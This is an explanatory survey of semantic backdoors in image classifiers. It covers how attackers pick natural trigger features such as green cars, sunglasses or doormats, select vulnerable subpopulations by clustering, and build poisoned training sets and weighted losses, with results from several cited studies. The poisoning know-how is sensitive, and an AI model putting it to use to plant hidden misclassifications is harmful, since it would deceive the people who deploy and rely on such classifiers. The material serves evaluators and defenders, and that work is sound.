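# Semantic backdoors in image classifiers

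## What a semantic backdoor is

A semantic backdoor is a hidden rule inside an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label from a fixed list. The rule makes the classifier give a label chosen by an attacker to pictures that share some natural feature, while it still labels ordinary pictures correctly. The usual example is a classifier that labels green cars as birds but correctly labels red cars, white cars, dogs and ships. The car's colour alone triggers the error, without any editing of the photograph. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues built such backdoors into a classifier in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), and a later paper on classifiers for graphs, *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025), credits them with the first research on the subject. Anyone who receives a model from someone else must judge whether it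 contains such a rule.

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes in the pixels of an image and returns a probability for every class on its list, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. A developer starts from a training set, which is a collection of labeled images. The training procedure compares the classifier's output for each image with the label in the set, expresses the difference as a number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over the training set as small as possible. The labels are the procedure's only standard of correctness, so if the set contains green cars labeled "bird", answering "bird" for green cars lowers the loss just as answering "dog" for dogs does.

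The main task is the classification the model is meant to perform, and the subtask is the rule the attacker adds. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a backdoor as one model learning two tasks at once. Ordinary multi-task learning gives each task its own outputs, but here both tasks share one output and one list of labels, so the attacker can only choose a wrong label that the main task already uses. This is the target label. The trigger feature is the natural property that activates the subtask. A model is poisoned if it was trained with the subtask and clean if it was not.

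A poisoned model's main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, kept out of training, that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of inputs with the trigger feature that it assigns the target label. Both can be high at once. In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a network to read coloured images of handwritten digits, but to classify every 8 on a blue background as a 3. The network reached 98.2% accuracy on clean inputs and a 98.3% attack success rate. An evaluator can compute the accuracy from ordinary test images but not the attack success rate, because that requires images with the trigger feature and the evaluator does not know what the feature is.

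### The definition, informal and formal

Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a semantic backdoor as one that makes the model produce an attacker-chosen output "on unmodified digital inputs", so the attacker doesn't have to alter the image file. In their examples, the model labels purple cars, or cars with a racing stripe, as birds. The attacker may choose a feature that already occurs in the world, such as a car colour, and then any such car in an image triggers the backdoor. Or the attacker may choose something that only they possess, such as a special hat or pair of glasses, and so control when the error happens.

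Sun and colleagues put this into a formal definition. They start from a general description of a backdoor attack with three components: a target label t, a key k, and an instance generator G that produces attack inputs from the key. The attacker wants the probability that the network outputs t to be high for every input in G(k), and this probability is the attack success rate. For a backdoor that responds to a sticker, the key is the sticker's pattern and the generator pastes it onto images. A semantic backdoor has to satisfy two further conditions:

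- the key comes from the natural features of the input space;
- the generator does not modify the input.

Because the generator may not modify images, it can only select from the available ones, in this case those that show green cars. The attacker gives the selected images the label t, adds them to the training set, and at test time waits for images of green cars.

The formal definition is stricter about training than the informal one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues restrict what happens when the model is in use, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expressly allow an attacker to manufacture training images with the feature if none are available. Sun and colleagues do not allow manufactured images. They exclude the composite attack, in which two objects appearing together activate the backdoor, because it uses manipulated training images. The difference matters to an evaluator mainly when the training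 data can be inspected, because under the stricter definition all the images are genuine and only their labels are false.

Researchers disagree on whether objects that somebody carries into the scene count as semantic triggers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count the attacker's special glasses as one. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also includes accessories and even plausible stickers in its "semantic" category. Sun and colleagues list spectacles separately, as a physical backdoor, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov group physical objects with pixel patterns because the attacker has to bring them along. A claim that a tool detects "semantic" backdoors may therefore rest on tests with sunglasses, and those tests are weak evidence that the tool can detect a trigger such as green cars.

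### The same car under three attacks

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a car as a bird.

To use a pixel-pattern backdoor, an attacker needs access to both the model's training and the images it later classifies. During training, he teaches the model that a certain pattern means "bird", and later he adds that pattern to a photograph of a car. Without the pattern, the poisoned model labels the photograph correctly. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a small "x" in the corner of images of handwritten digits, and then with a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which the network classified as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell by less than one percentage point.

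An adversarial example needs no access to training. The attacker takes a clean model and computes a small change to the pixels of the car photograph, chosen to push the output to "bird". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. The best-known picture in this literature shows a panda that a classifier takes for a gibbon after such a change. The original and altered images can look identical to the human eye, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains, but the definition does not require this. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the attacker must have designed the input to cause a mistake, and the true class, here "car", must have stayed the same.

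With a semantic backdoor, the attacker poisons the model but doesn't alter the images it classifies. For example, the model labels any photo of a green car "bird", whoever took it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that adversarial changes to an image exploit the model's existing boundaries between classes, while a backdoor moves those boundaries so that green cars are classified as birds.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude from this comparison that semantic backdoors are strictly more powerful than pixel-pattern ones. An attacker who uses a pixel pattern must both corrupt the model and alter the image at test time. But an attacker who can alter the image at test time could cause the same error in an uncorrupted model with an adversarial example, so poisoning gains him nothing. A semantic backdoor causes errors on images the attacker has never handled. In their example, an attacker wants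 a car's road-sign recognition system to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. He has no control over what the cameras record. With physical adversarial changes, he would have to alter hundreds of billboards in plain view. With a semantic backdoor, he does nothing after training, and every deployed copy of the model makes the mistake.

The argument is sound only as a ranking of attacks by the access they require. A universal pixel pattern works on any image that carries it, whereas the green-car subtask has no effect on a red car. An attacker who chooses a special hat as the trigger also has to intervene in the scene again. Gu and colleagues had already given a reason not to dismiss pixel patterns. Adversarial examples are something like bugs in honestly trained models, and better training may one day remove them, but a backdoor relies on what neural networks are meant to do, which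 is to recognise a property of an input and treat that input differently. This reasoning applies even more strongly when the property is a car's colour.

### Which inputs count, and what their correct label is

Researchers apply the idea to three different sets of inputs, and the meaning of "wrong label" changes from one to the next.

In the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, the inputs that activate the backdoor are rare members of a known class. A green car is unusual, but it still belongs to the main task's car class, which is the victim class. Its correct label is clear, so anyone who compares the photograph with the output can see the error. The standard image collection CIFAR-10, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, contains 30 green cars, so an ordinary test set may include a few. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov formalize this by defining inputs that activate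 a semantic backdoor as lying within the normal domain of the main task, whereas images with an added pattern lie outside it. They add that the activating inputs must be a small part of the domain, because the main task and the backdoor task assign them different labels and a model cannot satisfy both.

A less typical kind of semantic backdoor uses inputs that the main task covers in principle but that its data rarely contain. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) calls these edge-case backdoors. It defines an edge-case set as labelled examples whose probability under the input distribution is at most p, for some small p greater than zero. One of the paper's sets consists of aeroplanes in Southwest livery, which the poisoned model is meant to label as trucks; another consists of people in traditional Cretan costume. These pictures still have a correct label, and a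 clean model would normally predict it, since Wang and colleagues require inputs that look easy. But none of the pictures occurs in the task's training or test data, so an evaluator using that test set won't see the error until a real case turns up. Wang and colleagues also point out that the failures, though rare overall, can fall disproportionately on small groups of users.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, define a semantic backdoor as one that natural but out-of-distribution inputs activate, meaning inputs of a kind that the main task's data do not contain. Formally, the attacker adds to the clean training set a second set of images, all with the target label, from a distribution that has little or no overlap with the task's. For a classifier of vehicles and animals, these might be photographs of lighthouses with the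 label "bird". This kind of backdoor has no victim class, and none of the classifier's labels is correct for a lighthouse. A clean model must also give a lighthouse some wrong label, but the poisoned model consistently gives the one the attacker chose. For this reason, when Berta and colleagues build poisoned models for comparison, they require backdoor images that do not activate the target label in a clean model more than random natural images do.

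These usages are not fully consistent. Berta and colleagues cite the green cars as an example of a semantic backdoor, yet a green car is well inside the task that CIFAR-10 defines. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs of probability zero from their definition because such inputs are easier to detect than inputs from the tail, while Berta and colleagues consider semantic backdoors significantly harder to detect than trigger patterns. These two claims are compatible because detecting an unusual input is a different task from finding a backdoor in a model. A filter that examines each incoming image may well flag a lighthouse as out of place, but an evaluator who has only the model has no lighthouse image to test it with and no reason to think of trying one.

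So an evaluator should settle which inputs are meant before reading any result. Sun and colleagues, for example, aim to report a victim class and a target label, but a backdoor triggered by lighthouses has no victim class.

### Who can insert one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers on machine learning by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they act. A 2025 presentation by Vassilev on the same subject lists four capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and query access. An attacker with only query access can submit images and read the resulting labels, but cannot plant anything in the model. The other three capabilities closely match those of the people who could insert a semantic backdoor.

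The least privileged attacker is someone who can change labels, such as a dishonest annotator. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who relabels some of the training images, has no direct access to the model, and need not know its architecture or training algorithm.

A supplier who trains the model has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues consider a customer who outsources training, and another who downloads a finished model and adapts it. The supplier may add images, change labels, alter the training settings or set the parameters by hand. The only constraint is that the customer measures the model's accuracy on her own images and rejects the model if its accuracy is too low. A semantic backdoor with a rare trigger feature passes this check. Berta and colleagues also assume this kind of attacker, because they think it is hard to get out-of-distribution images, which are unrelated to the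 task, into someone else's training set merely by publishing them. Abbasi and colleagues also consider attackers who can tamper with a finished model's parameters, for instance in a public repository.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe an attacker who secretly changes the part of a training library that computes the loss. The attacker never sees the training data or the resulting model, and the model's developer may be honest and train on trusted data. At the time of their study, the tests for three popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value, so human code review was the only defence.

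The last position exists only in federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stay with their owners, for instance on users' phones. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each of them trains it further on private data and sends back the resulting changes, which the server averages into a new model for the next round. There may be thousands or millions of participants, and the rounds can continue after the model is in use. Keeping the data with their owners protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking what anyone trained on. Many designs also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that stops the server from inspecting individual contributions. A malicious participant therefore controls his own data, his training procedure and the changes he submits, but not the averaging or the honest participants'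 contributions, which can dilute his.

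## Choosing the subtask: which inputs and which wrong label

Every attacker described above must choose which inputs the model will misclassify and which wrong label it will give them. These choices determine who triggers the error, how much it lowers main-task accuracy, and how many training images the attacker has to find.

### Features that occur anyway and features the attacker brings

If the trigger is a feature that occurs anyway, such as a car colour, strangers will set off the error. The attacker can't choose the moment or the victim, and the owner of a green car may notice the mistake and report it. This kind of trigger suits an attacker who wants a product to fail for many people at once. Someone who wants a face recognition system to take him for somebody else would do better with a feature that only he has, such as an unusual hat, because nobody is likely to come across the error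 before he uses it.

Ordinary objects that people wear can work very well as triggers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then adapted three existing face recognition networks to these ten people. A quarter of the training images showed the trigger object and were labeled as the target person. On one of the networks, VGG16, six of the seven objects gave attack success rates between 98% and 100%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 98% or higher. The other two networks lost more accuracy. On ResNet50, for example, the dots and both tattoos lowered it from 99% to about 90%, which a careful customer might well notice.

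The earrings failed as a trigger because they sat beside the face. Their success rate on VGG16 was 69%, and they pulled another network's accuracy down to 63%. Wenger and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most to the network's decisions and found them concentrated on the face, so an object beside the face had little influence on the output. They confirmed this by moving the objects digitally. Earrings placed on the face had a 99% success rate, and moving sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. Size doesn't explain the earrings' failure, because the tattoos were about as small.

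The main task limits the attacker's choice of feature, because a subtask can only use information that the network extracts from the image. The limit may be looser than this experiment suggests, because Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last layers of networks that had already learned to recognise faces. A supplier who trains every layer could teach the network to extract other features as well. A car's colour is part of the object that the classifier has to recognise anyway.

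The default attacker could poison photographs of every person in the system. A second experiment tested a weaker attacker, who contributed the ten volunteers' pictures to a system that recognized 65 other people and wanted the volunteers mistaken for one of those 65. Sunglasses, the bandana and the tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

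### Triggers already present in public photographs

An attacker may not need to collect thousands of photographs by hand. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear next to other objects. For example, if many photographs of tigers, cougars and pickup trucks also contain a chain-link fence, an attacker can make the fence the trigger by relabelling those photographs and leaving the labels on the fenceless ones unchanged.

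The search builds a network of object classes, linking two classes if they appear in the same photographs and weighting each link by the number of those photographs. A useful trigger is an object with many strong links. From the classes linked to it, the method picks ones that seldom appear together, since otherwise the model might associate one of those classes, instead of the trigger, with the target label. In ImageNet, the method found triggers including jeans, chain-link fences and doormats. Doormats could be used as a trigger with several breeds of dog, guinea pigs and loafers.

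On ten-class tasks built from Open Images, with a fifth of the training data poisoned, the backdoored models reached 72% main-task accuracy and a 68% attack success rate. Models trained without the backdoor reached 79% and 0%. The loss of seven percentage points in accuracy is large compared with the loss from a backdoor that uses a rare feature, though Wenger and colleagues call it small. When they skipped the step that separates overlapping classes, accuracy fell to 58%.

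These triggers can appear in a photograph whether or not the attacker puts them there. An attacker can put a doormat under a dog, but many dogs lie on doormats anyway. Wenger and colleagues discarded triggers such as hands and eyes because people would set them off by accident, but they kept jeans, which are also common. Since the attacker only relabels genuine photographs, the attack also meets Sun and colleagues' strict definition of a semantic backdoor.

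### Pairs of objects

An attacker can also combine two features that are common on their own. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label an image "bird" when it shows both an aeroplane and a car. A classifier computes a raw score for every class before it outputs a label, and an image with two objects produces high scores for both of their classes. The poisoned training data assign this combination to a third class, so the network only has to learn a new response to two features it already detects.

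Since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and show one object each, Lin and colleagues made their pairs by stitching together halves of two pictures. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.4%, and the model labeled 80.8% of stitched test images "bird". An earlier version without precautions had a success rate of 98.4%, but the model had learned to respond to the seam between the halves rather than the pair of objects. Success rates measured on manufactured images can therefore overstate how well a model has learned the natural feature.

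Their experiments on object detection, where a model locates and names every object in a photograph, avoid this weakness. Public collections already contain photographs of people holding umbrellas overhead, and Lin and colleagues used 836 of them, about 0.7% of the training set, to teach a detector to report a traffic light in such scenes. The attack scored 0.77 with natural photographs and 0.73 with stitched ones, on the usual 0-to-1 scale for detectors. Ordinary performance stayed within 0.003 of the clean model's. In their example, an umbrella that nobody holds overhead does not trigger the error, so the spatial arrangement is part of the feature. A few photographs that the researchers took themselves also triggered the backdoor.

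Sun and colleagues excluded composite attacks because the training images are manipulated. That is true of the version that stitches aeroplanes and cars together, but not of the version trained on real photographs of people with umbrellas. Two scanners of the time missed the aeroplane-and-car backdoor, but the detector presented in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) correctly identified "bird" as the infected label.

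### What rarity buys and what it costs

Aeroplanes and cars are two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but almost none of its images show both. Attackers want rare combinations like this for two reasons, both of which can be explained with simple arithmetic.

The choice of subtask affects main-task accuracy. Let r be the share of ordinary inputs that have the trigger feature. If the model gives all of them the target label and otherwise behaves as before, its accuracy falls by at most r. CIFAR-10 has 30 green cars among its 60,000 images, so mislabelling them lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. Mislabelling all cars would lower it by up to ten percentage points.

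Contrary training data, meaning correctly labelled images with the trigger feature, makes a backdoor harder to plant. Suppose the training set has c correctly labelled green cars and m green cars labelled "bird", and the model cannot tell one green car from another. The standard classification loss is then smallest when the model gives "bird" a probability of m/(m + c) for a green car, so "bird" becomes the predicted label only if the false labels outnumber the correct ones. An annotator who relabels existing images lowers c each time he raises m. An attacker who can only add images has to outnumber the correctly labelled ones, which is easy for green cars and very hard for white ones. Real networks can distinguish individual cars, so the false labels don't strictly need to be in the majority, but correctly labelled examples still make the backdoor harder to plant.

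A rare feature leaves the attacker with few genuine images to train on, and a model that sees only a handful of examples may memorise them without learning the feature they share. Manufactured images can help. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto training photographs, and real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor about as reliably as pasted ones did. A rare feature also affects few inputs, so an attacker who wants widespread failures must choose a more common one and accept a greater loss of accuracy.

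The edge-case backdoors of Wang and colleagues take rarity to its limit. In symbols, with P_X for the probability distribution of the main task's inputs, a set of labelled examples D_edge is a p-edge-case set if

P_X(x) ≤ p for every (x, y) in D_edge,

where p is small and greater than zero. The definition places no condition on the labels y, which the attacker chooses and which may or may not be correct. Taken literally, the inequality says little about photographs, because almost any individual photograph has a negligible probability. It makes sense as a comparison: the task's data contain many images similar to a white aeroplane and few or none similar to one in Southwest livery. The inequality also admits inputs of probability zero, so their exclusion depends on a separate remark by Wang and colleagues and not on the formula.

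Besides the aircraft example, Wang and colleagues train a digit classifier to label sevens from ARDIS, another collection of handwritten digits, as ones. In such cases, almost no other training data contradicts the attacker's label, which also affects how long a subtask survives in joint training.

### The target label and the clean model's own errors

The attacker usually picks as the target label the main-task class that would do the most damage if the model predicted it. The choice of label seems to affect success less than the choice of feature does. Wenger and colleagues repeated their attacks with each of the ten volunteers as the target. For the six effective objects on VGG16, the standard deviation of the success rate across targets was at most three percentage points.

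But a high success rate means little if a clean model gives the same inputs the same label, so the two models' rates need to be compared. In the ten-volunteer experiment, the rate without a trigger was about 10%, as correct recognition alone would produce when one person in ten is the target. In the experiment with objects in public photographs, it was 0%, so nearly all of the 68% is due to the poisoning. Lin and colleagues report only that their clean models' rate was very low.

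Some clean models do have high rates. Lin and colleagues mention deer antlers: in an honestly trained classifier, antlers are such a distinctive sign of the class "deer" that adding them to a picture of something else can make the model answer "deer". Researchers call such flaws natural backdoors, because they arise in ordinary training without an attacker. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, took 20 kinds of planted backdoor as a guide and looked for their counterparts in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They found 315. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of them. (Wenger and colleagues use "natural backdoor" differently, for the fences and doormats that an attacker can exploit by relabelling.)

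Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either. That is a good reason to fix them, but someone judging whether a supplier has tampered with a model can't treat every natural backdoor as evidence of tampering. With more than five per model on average, that would lead to many false accusations.

The same difficulty explains why Berta and colleagues excluded the class nearest to the target class when they chose an out-of-distribution class to trigger the backdoor. A clean classifier with a class "horse" and no class for zebras will probably label most zebras "horse" because that is the closest answer available. An attacker who trains the model to do so changes almost nothing, so failing to distinguish this model from a clean one matters little. A model that consistently labels lighthouses "bird" is much harder to explain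 without an attacker.

### Selecting a group by annotation or by clustering

So far the attacker has started with a feature he can name, but he can also use the data to choose which inputs to attack. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. It formalises the attacker's choice as a filter function F that returns 1 for members of the group and 0 for everything else. The paper's attacker can add images to the training set but can't remove or relabel any. He doesn't know the exact training data and has only a separate sample from the same source.

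"Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks" proposes two ways to build the filter that selects the target images. FeatureMatch uses annotations that are finer than the task's labels or independent of them, such as the colour of a car or the age of a person in a photograph. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a model on his own sample, records the activations of an inner layer for each image, and uses them to cluster the images, typically into 100 groups. He picks one group and adds images from it to the victim's training data, all with the same wrong label. The poisoning rate α is the number of added images divided by the number of group members already in the training data, so α = 1 means one mislabelled image for each original group member.

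Jagielski and colleagues measure two quantities on test images that the attacker has never seen:

- target damage, the increase in the error rate on inputs with F(x) = 1, compared with a clean model;
- collateral damage, the same increase on inputs with F(x) = 0.

Target damage is a looser measure than attack success rate because it counts any wrong label. The definition extends easily to an attacker who wants one specific wrong label.

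On CIFAR-10, the attack was tested on a large network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. At α = 1, target damage was 73.8 percentage points for the most affected group and averaged 61.6 points over the five most affected. An attack on a single group reportedly used as few as 126 poisoned images in a training set of 25,000. At α = 0.5, where genuine examples outnumbered false ones two to one, the most affected group lost 42.6 points. Doubling the poison from α = 1 to α = 2 hardly increased the damage. A small network trained from scratch was more resistant, with target damage of 34.8 points for the worst group at α = 1.

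Little of the damage spread beyond the target groups. Outside the five most affected groups, error on CIFAR-10 rose by an average of 1.3 points for the large network and 1.4 for the small one. The largest increase was 2.9 points, for the large network on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs used for gender classification. These increases are still far larger than the 0.05 points that targeting green cars would add, because a cluster makes up more of the data than a rare colour does and has less sharp edges.

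Clusters were more vulnerable than annotated groups. On UTKFace with a smaller trainable model and α = 2, the five most affected groups lost an average of 19.2 points when Jagielski and colleagues selected them by race and age, and 33.5 points when they selected them by clustering. Damage also depended on the layer used for clustering, averaging 18.7 points on CIFAR-10 with raw pixels and 32.7 with the last layer. A group is easier to poison when the network represents its members as similar, because the model can then change its prediction for all of them together. When the attacker had to guess the network's design and clustered with a different one, damage fell to about 16 points.

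All these figures describe the worst-affected of many groups, so they overstate what an attacker could do to a group fixed in advance. They are also imprecise for single groups, because dividing 6,054 test faces into 100 clusters leaves only about 60 per cluster. No group lost all its accuracy, even at α = 2. Still, an evaluator can't rely on a list of plausible colours and accessories. Some clusters fit a description such as "green cars", but the method doesn't require one, and the list would miss groups that have no obvious description.

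The annotations show which groups of people the model may misclassify. On UTKFace, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for the most vulnerable group, people of one age range in the category "Latino/Middle Eastern", and by 15.2 percentage points for white people aged 30 to 45. The model received only pixels, not the annotations, so it had learned these characteristics from the faces.

### Why some groups are easier to poison

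Jagielski and colleagues suspected that groups near the boundary between two classes, where a model is least confident, would be the easiest targets. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, examined this with stronger attacks and many more groups. They define how hard a group is to attack as the size of the smallest poisoning set that makes the model give the target label to at least half the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. They leave out groups on which the clean model already makes that many errors, for the same reason Berta and colleagues leave out the nearest outside class.

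The first experiments used artificial two-dimensional data with an adjustable distance between the two classes. Nearly every group was easy to poison when the classes overlapped, with only small differences between groups. When the classes were well separated, difficulty depended much more on the individual group, for instance on its position relative to the rest of the data.

The difference in loss between two models predicted well how hard a group is to poison. One is the clean model, and the other misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. Both losses are computed on the clean training data, and a small difference means the group is easy to poison. The difference measures how much the subtask conflicts with the clean data, and it reflects several of the considerations above. A rare group adds little to the total loss even if the model gets all of it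 wrong. If the model can separate a group from its neighbours, it can change the group's label without affecting theirs, which also keeps the loss low. The theoretical limit on defences that Jagielski and colleagues prove likewise assumes a learner that decides group by group.

The relationship also held on Adult, a standard dataset of census records used to predict income. Rose and colleagues searched it for plain-language descriptions that would distinguish vulnerable groups from resistant ones. They found some that worked within a selected set of groups, but these were hard to generalise. They tested only linear classifiers with two classes, and no images, so the loss difference is a plausible but not established guide for image classifiers. An evaluator could estimate the loss difference only for groups she has already thought of.

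### Example subtasks

The table sets out subtasks from the work discussed so far. "None" means that the main task has no correct label for the input.

| Trigger feature | True class | Target label | Source of the images | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green paint | Car | Bird | Photographs already in CIFAR-10 | Bagdasaryan and colleagues |
| Blue background | Handwritten 8 | 3 | Coloured images of digits | Sun and colleagues |
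| Southwest livery | Aeroplane | Truck | Photographs from outside the task's data | Wang and colleagues |
| Handwriting from the Ardis collection | 7 | 1 | A second collection of digits | Wang and colleagues |
| Sunglasses | Any of ten volunteers | One chosen volunteer | Photographs taken for the purpose | Wenger and colleagues |
| Chain-link fence | Tiger, cougar, pickup truck and others | One chosen class | Relabelled ImageNet photographs | Wenger and colleagues |
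| Aeroplane and car together | None as a single label | Bird | Stitched halves of CIFAR-10 images | Lin and colleagues |
| Person holding an umbrella overhead | Person and umbrella | Traffic light | Photographs from a public detection dataset | Lin and colleagues |
| Membership of a cluster | The cluster's majority class | One other class | A separate sample from the same source | Jagielski and colleagues |
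| Lighthouse (illustrative) | None | Bird | Photographs unrelated to the task | The kind of backdoor Berta and colleagues study |

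## Training one model to do both tasks

A supplier who trains the whole model can add one of these subtasks by putting the mislabelled images into the training set and running the usual training procedure. This works because the procedure treats every label as correct.

### The poisoned training set

Berta and colleagues write the poisoned training set as

D_p = D ∪ B,

where D is the clean set and B holds the subtask examples, all with the target label t. Let f(x, θ) be the output for image x of a classifier with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss on a single image. Training on D_p then means choosing θ to minimise

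Σ over (x, y) in D of ℓ(f(x, θ), y) + Σ over (x, t) in B of ℓ(f(x, θ), t).

The first sum is the main task and the second is the subtask. Both use the same parameters, and each image counts once, whichever set it comes from.

The formula describes an attacker who adds images. An attacker who relabels existing images also removes the originals from D. Sun and colleagues choose a feature by hand and a target label at random, then change the label of every training image that has the feature, so that no correctly labelled green cars, for example, remain in the training data.

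B can be very small. Thirty green cars in a training set of 50,000 supply only 0.06% of the terms in the loss, but their influence grows during training. Suppose the network has learned the ordinary images, so that each has a loss of 0.01, while each green car labelled "bird" still has a loss of 5. The ordinary images then contribute about 500 to the total loss and the green cars contribute 150, which is almost a quarter of it.

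### Why ordinary cars must keep their labels

If the supplier trained only on B, many rules would fit the data perfectly, including "everything is a bird", "cars are birds", "green things are birds" and "green cars are birds", and nothing in B would favour the last one. Red and white cars labelled "car" rule out the first two, because a model that follows either rule gets all of them wrong. Green frogs labelled "frog" rule out the third. D therefore has to contain members of the victim class without the trigger feature and other objects with it. The full CIFAR-10 set already includes both, but a supplier who adapts a finished model with a handful of new images has to supply them.

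Bagdasaryan and colleagues mix correctly labelled and mislabelled images in every batch, the small group of images used in one training step. In the car experiments, 20 of the 64 images in a batch had the trigger feature. The researchers report the effect of having too few correctly labelled images only for a pixel-pattern backdoor. That model needed 20,000 of them, and with too few it labelled most inputs "bird". No comparable experiment seems to have trained a semantic backdoor without the ordinary cars.

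Berta and colleagues observed a milder form of the same problem. Their poisoned models often gave the target label to unfamiliar images in general, not only to the kind the attacker had chosen. A likely reason is that every unfamiliar image in the training set had the target label, so no example contradicted the broader rule.

### An 8 on a blue background

Sun and colleagues used MNIST-M, a dataset that combines handwritten digits with patches cut at random from colour photographs. The background is unrelated to the digit, so a clean network learns to ignore it. They changed the labels of the 8s on blue backgrounds to 3 and trained a DenseNet, a common type of image network, on the relabelled data.

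The poisoned network has to take the background into account in exactly one case. An 8 on red is still an 8, a 5 on blue is still a 5, and a 3 is a 3 on any background. To see how little this requires, let a be 1 if the strokes form an 8 and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the background is blue and 0 otherwise. A single artificial neuron that computes

max(0, a + b − 1)

outputs 1 for an 8 on blue and 0 for everything else. If that output raises the score for "3" and lowers the score for "8" by enough, the subtask works and no other image is affected. A real network has no such tidy signals and may spread the rule over many neurons. But a network that can already recognise shapes and colours has little left to learn. Sun and colleagues give a similar account of green cars, in which neurons that respond to "green" and to "wheels" jointly contribute to the wrong class.

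The poisoned network classifies 98.2% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 99% for a clean DenseNet. The two tasks are not fully separate inside the poisoned network. Apart from 3s themselves, ordinary 8s produce the highest raw score for "3" of any digit. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the subtask, which they say trained the network to treat the shape of an 8 as partial evidence for "3". But the two digits look alike, so a clean network may show some of the same effect.

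They trained 13 more poisoned models in the same way, with 11 other subtasks. The table compares each poisoned model with a clean model of the same design.

| Images and network | Subtask | Clean model's accuracy | Poisoned model's accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Green car → frog | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Car before a striped wall → truck | 88% | 86% | 100% |
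| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Green car → frog | 89% | 87% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Car before a striped wall → truck | 89% | 88% | 83% |
| Traffic signs, VGG11 | "Turn left" on dark background → 20 km/h limit | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Traffic signs, VGG11 | "Keep left" on dark background → end of speed limit | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Clothing, MobileNetV2 | T-shirt with horizontal stripes → pullover | 90% | 91% | 94% |
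| Clothing, MobileNetV2 | Plaid shirt → coat | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST-M, DenseNet | 8 on blue → 3 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST-M, DenseNet | 2 on black → 3 | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Sign language, MobileNet | "A" in good light → "E" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sign language, MobileNet | "Z" in poor light → "L" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caltech101, ShuffleNetV2 | Black-and-white brain → Garfield | 85% | 83% | 100% |
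| Caltech101, ShuffleNetV2 | Kangaroo on grass → face | 85% | 82% | 100% |

Most of the differences in accuracy are small, and some probably have little to do with the backdoor. Mislabelled green cars make up about 0.05% of the images, so they can't account for a drop of three percentage points. Both clothing models with a backdoor were slightly more accurate than the clean one, which suggests that accuracy varies by a point or so from one training run to the next. Berta and colleagues also found that their poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones.

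The success rates on CIFAR-10 were measured on very few photographs. When Sun and colleagues later tried to remove the green-car backdoors, the success rate changed in steps of one seventh, so the test set apparently contained seven green cars. The 83% success rate for the striped wall is probably five photographs out of six.

### Two losses with adjustable weights

When the supplier simply adds images, their number fixes how much the subtask counts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat the two tasks separately. Write L_main for the average loss on ordinary images with their correct labels, and L_sub for the average loss on images with the trigger feature and the target label. Training then minimises

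α₀ L_main + α₁ L_sub,

where the weights α₀ and α₁ are at least zero and add up to 1. Pooling D and B in one training set is the special case in which α₁ equals B's share of the images. If α₁ is too small, the model may fail to learn the subtask, and if it is too large, the main task suffers.

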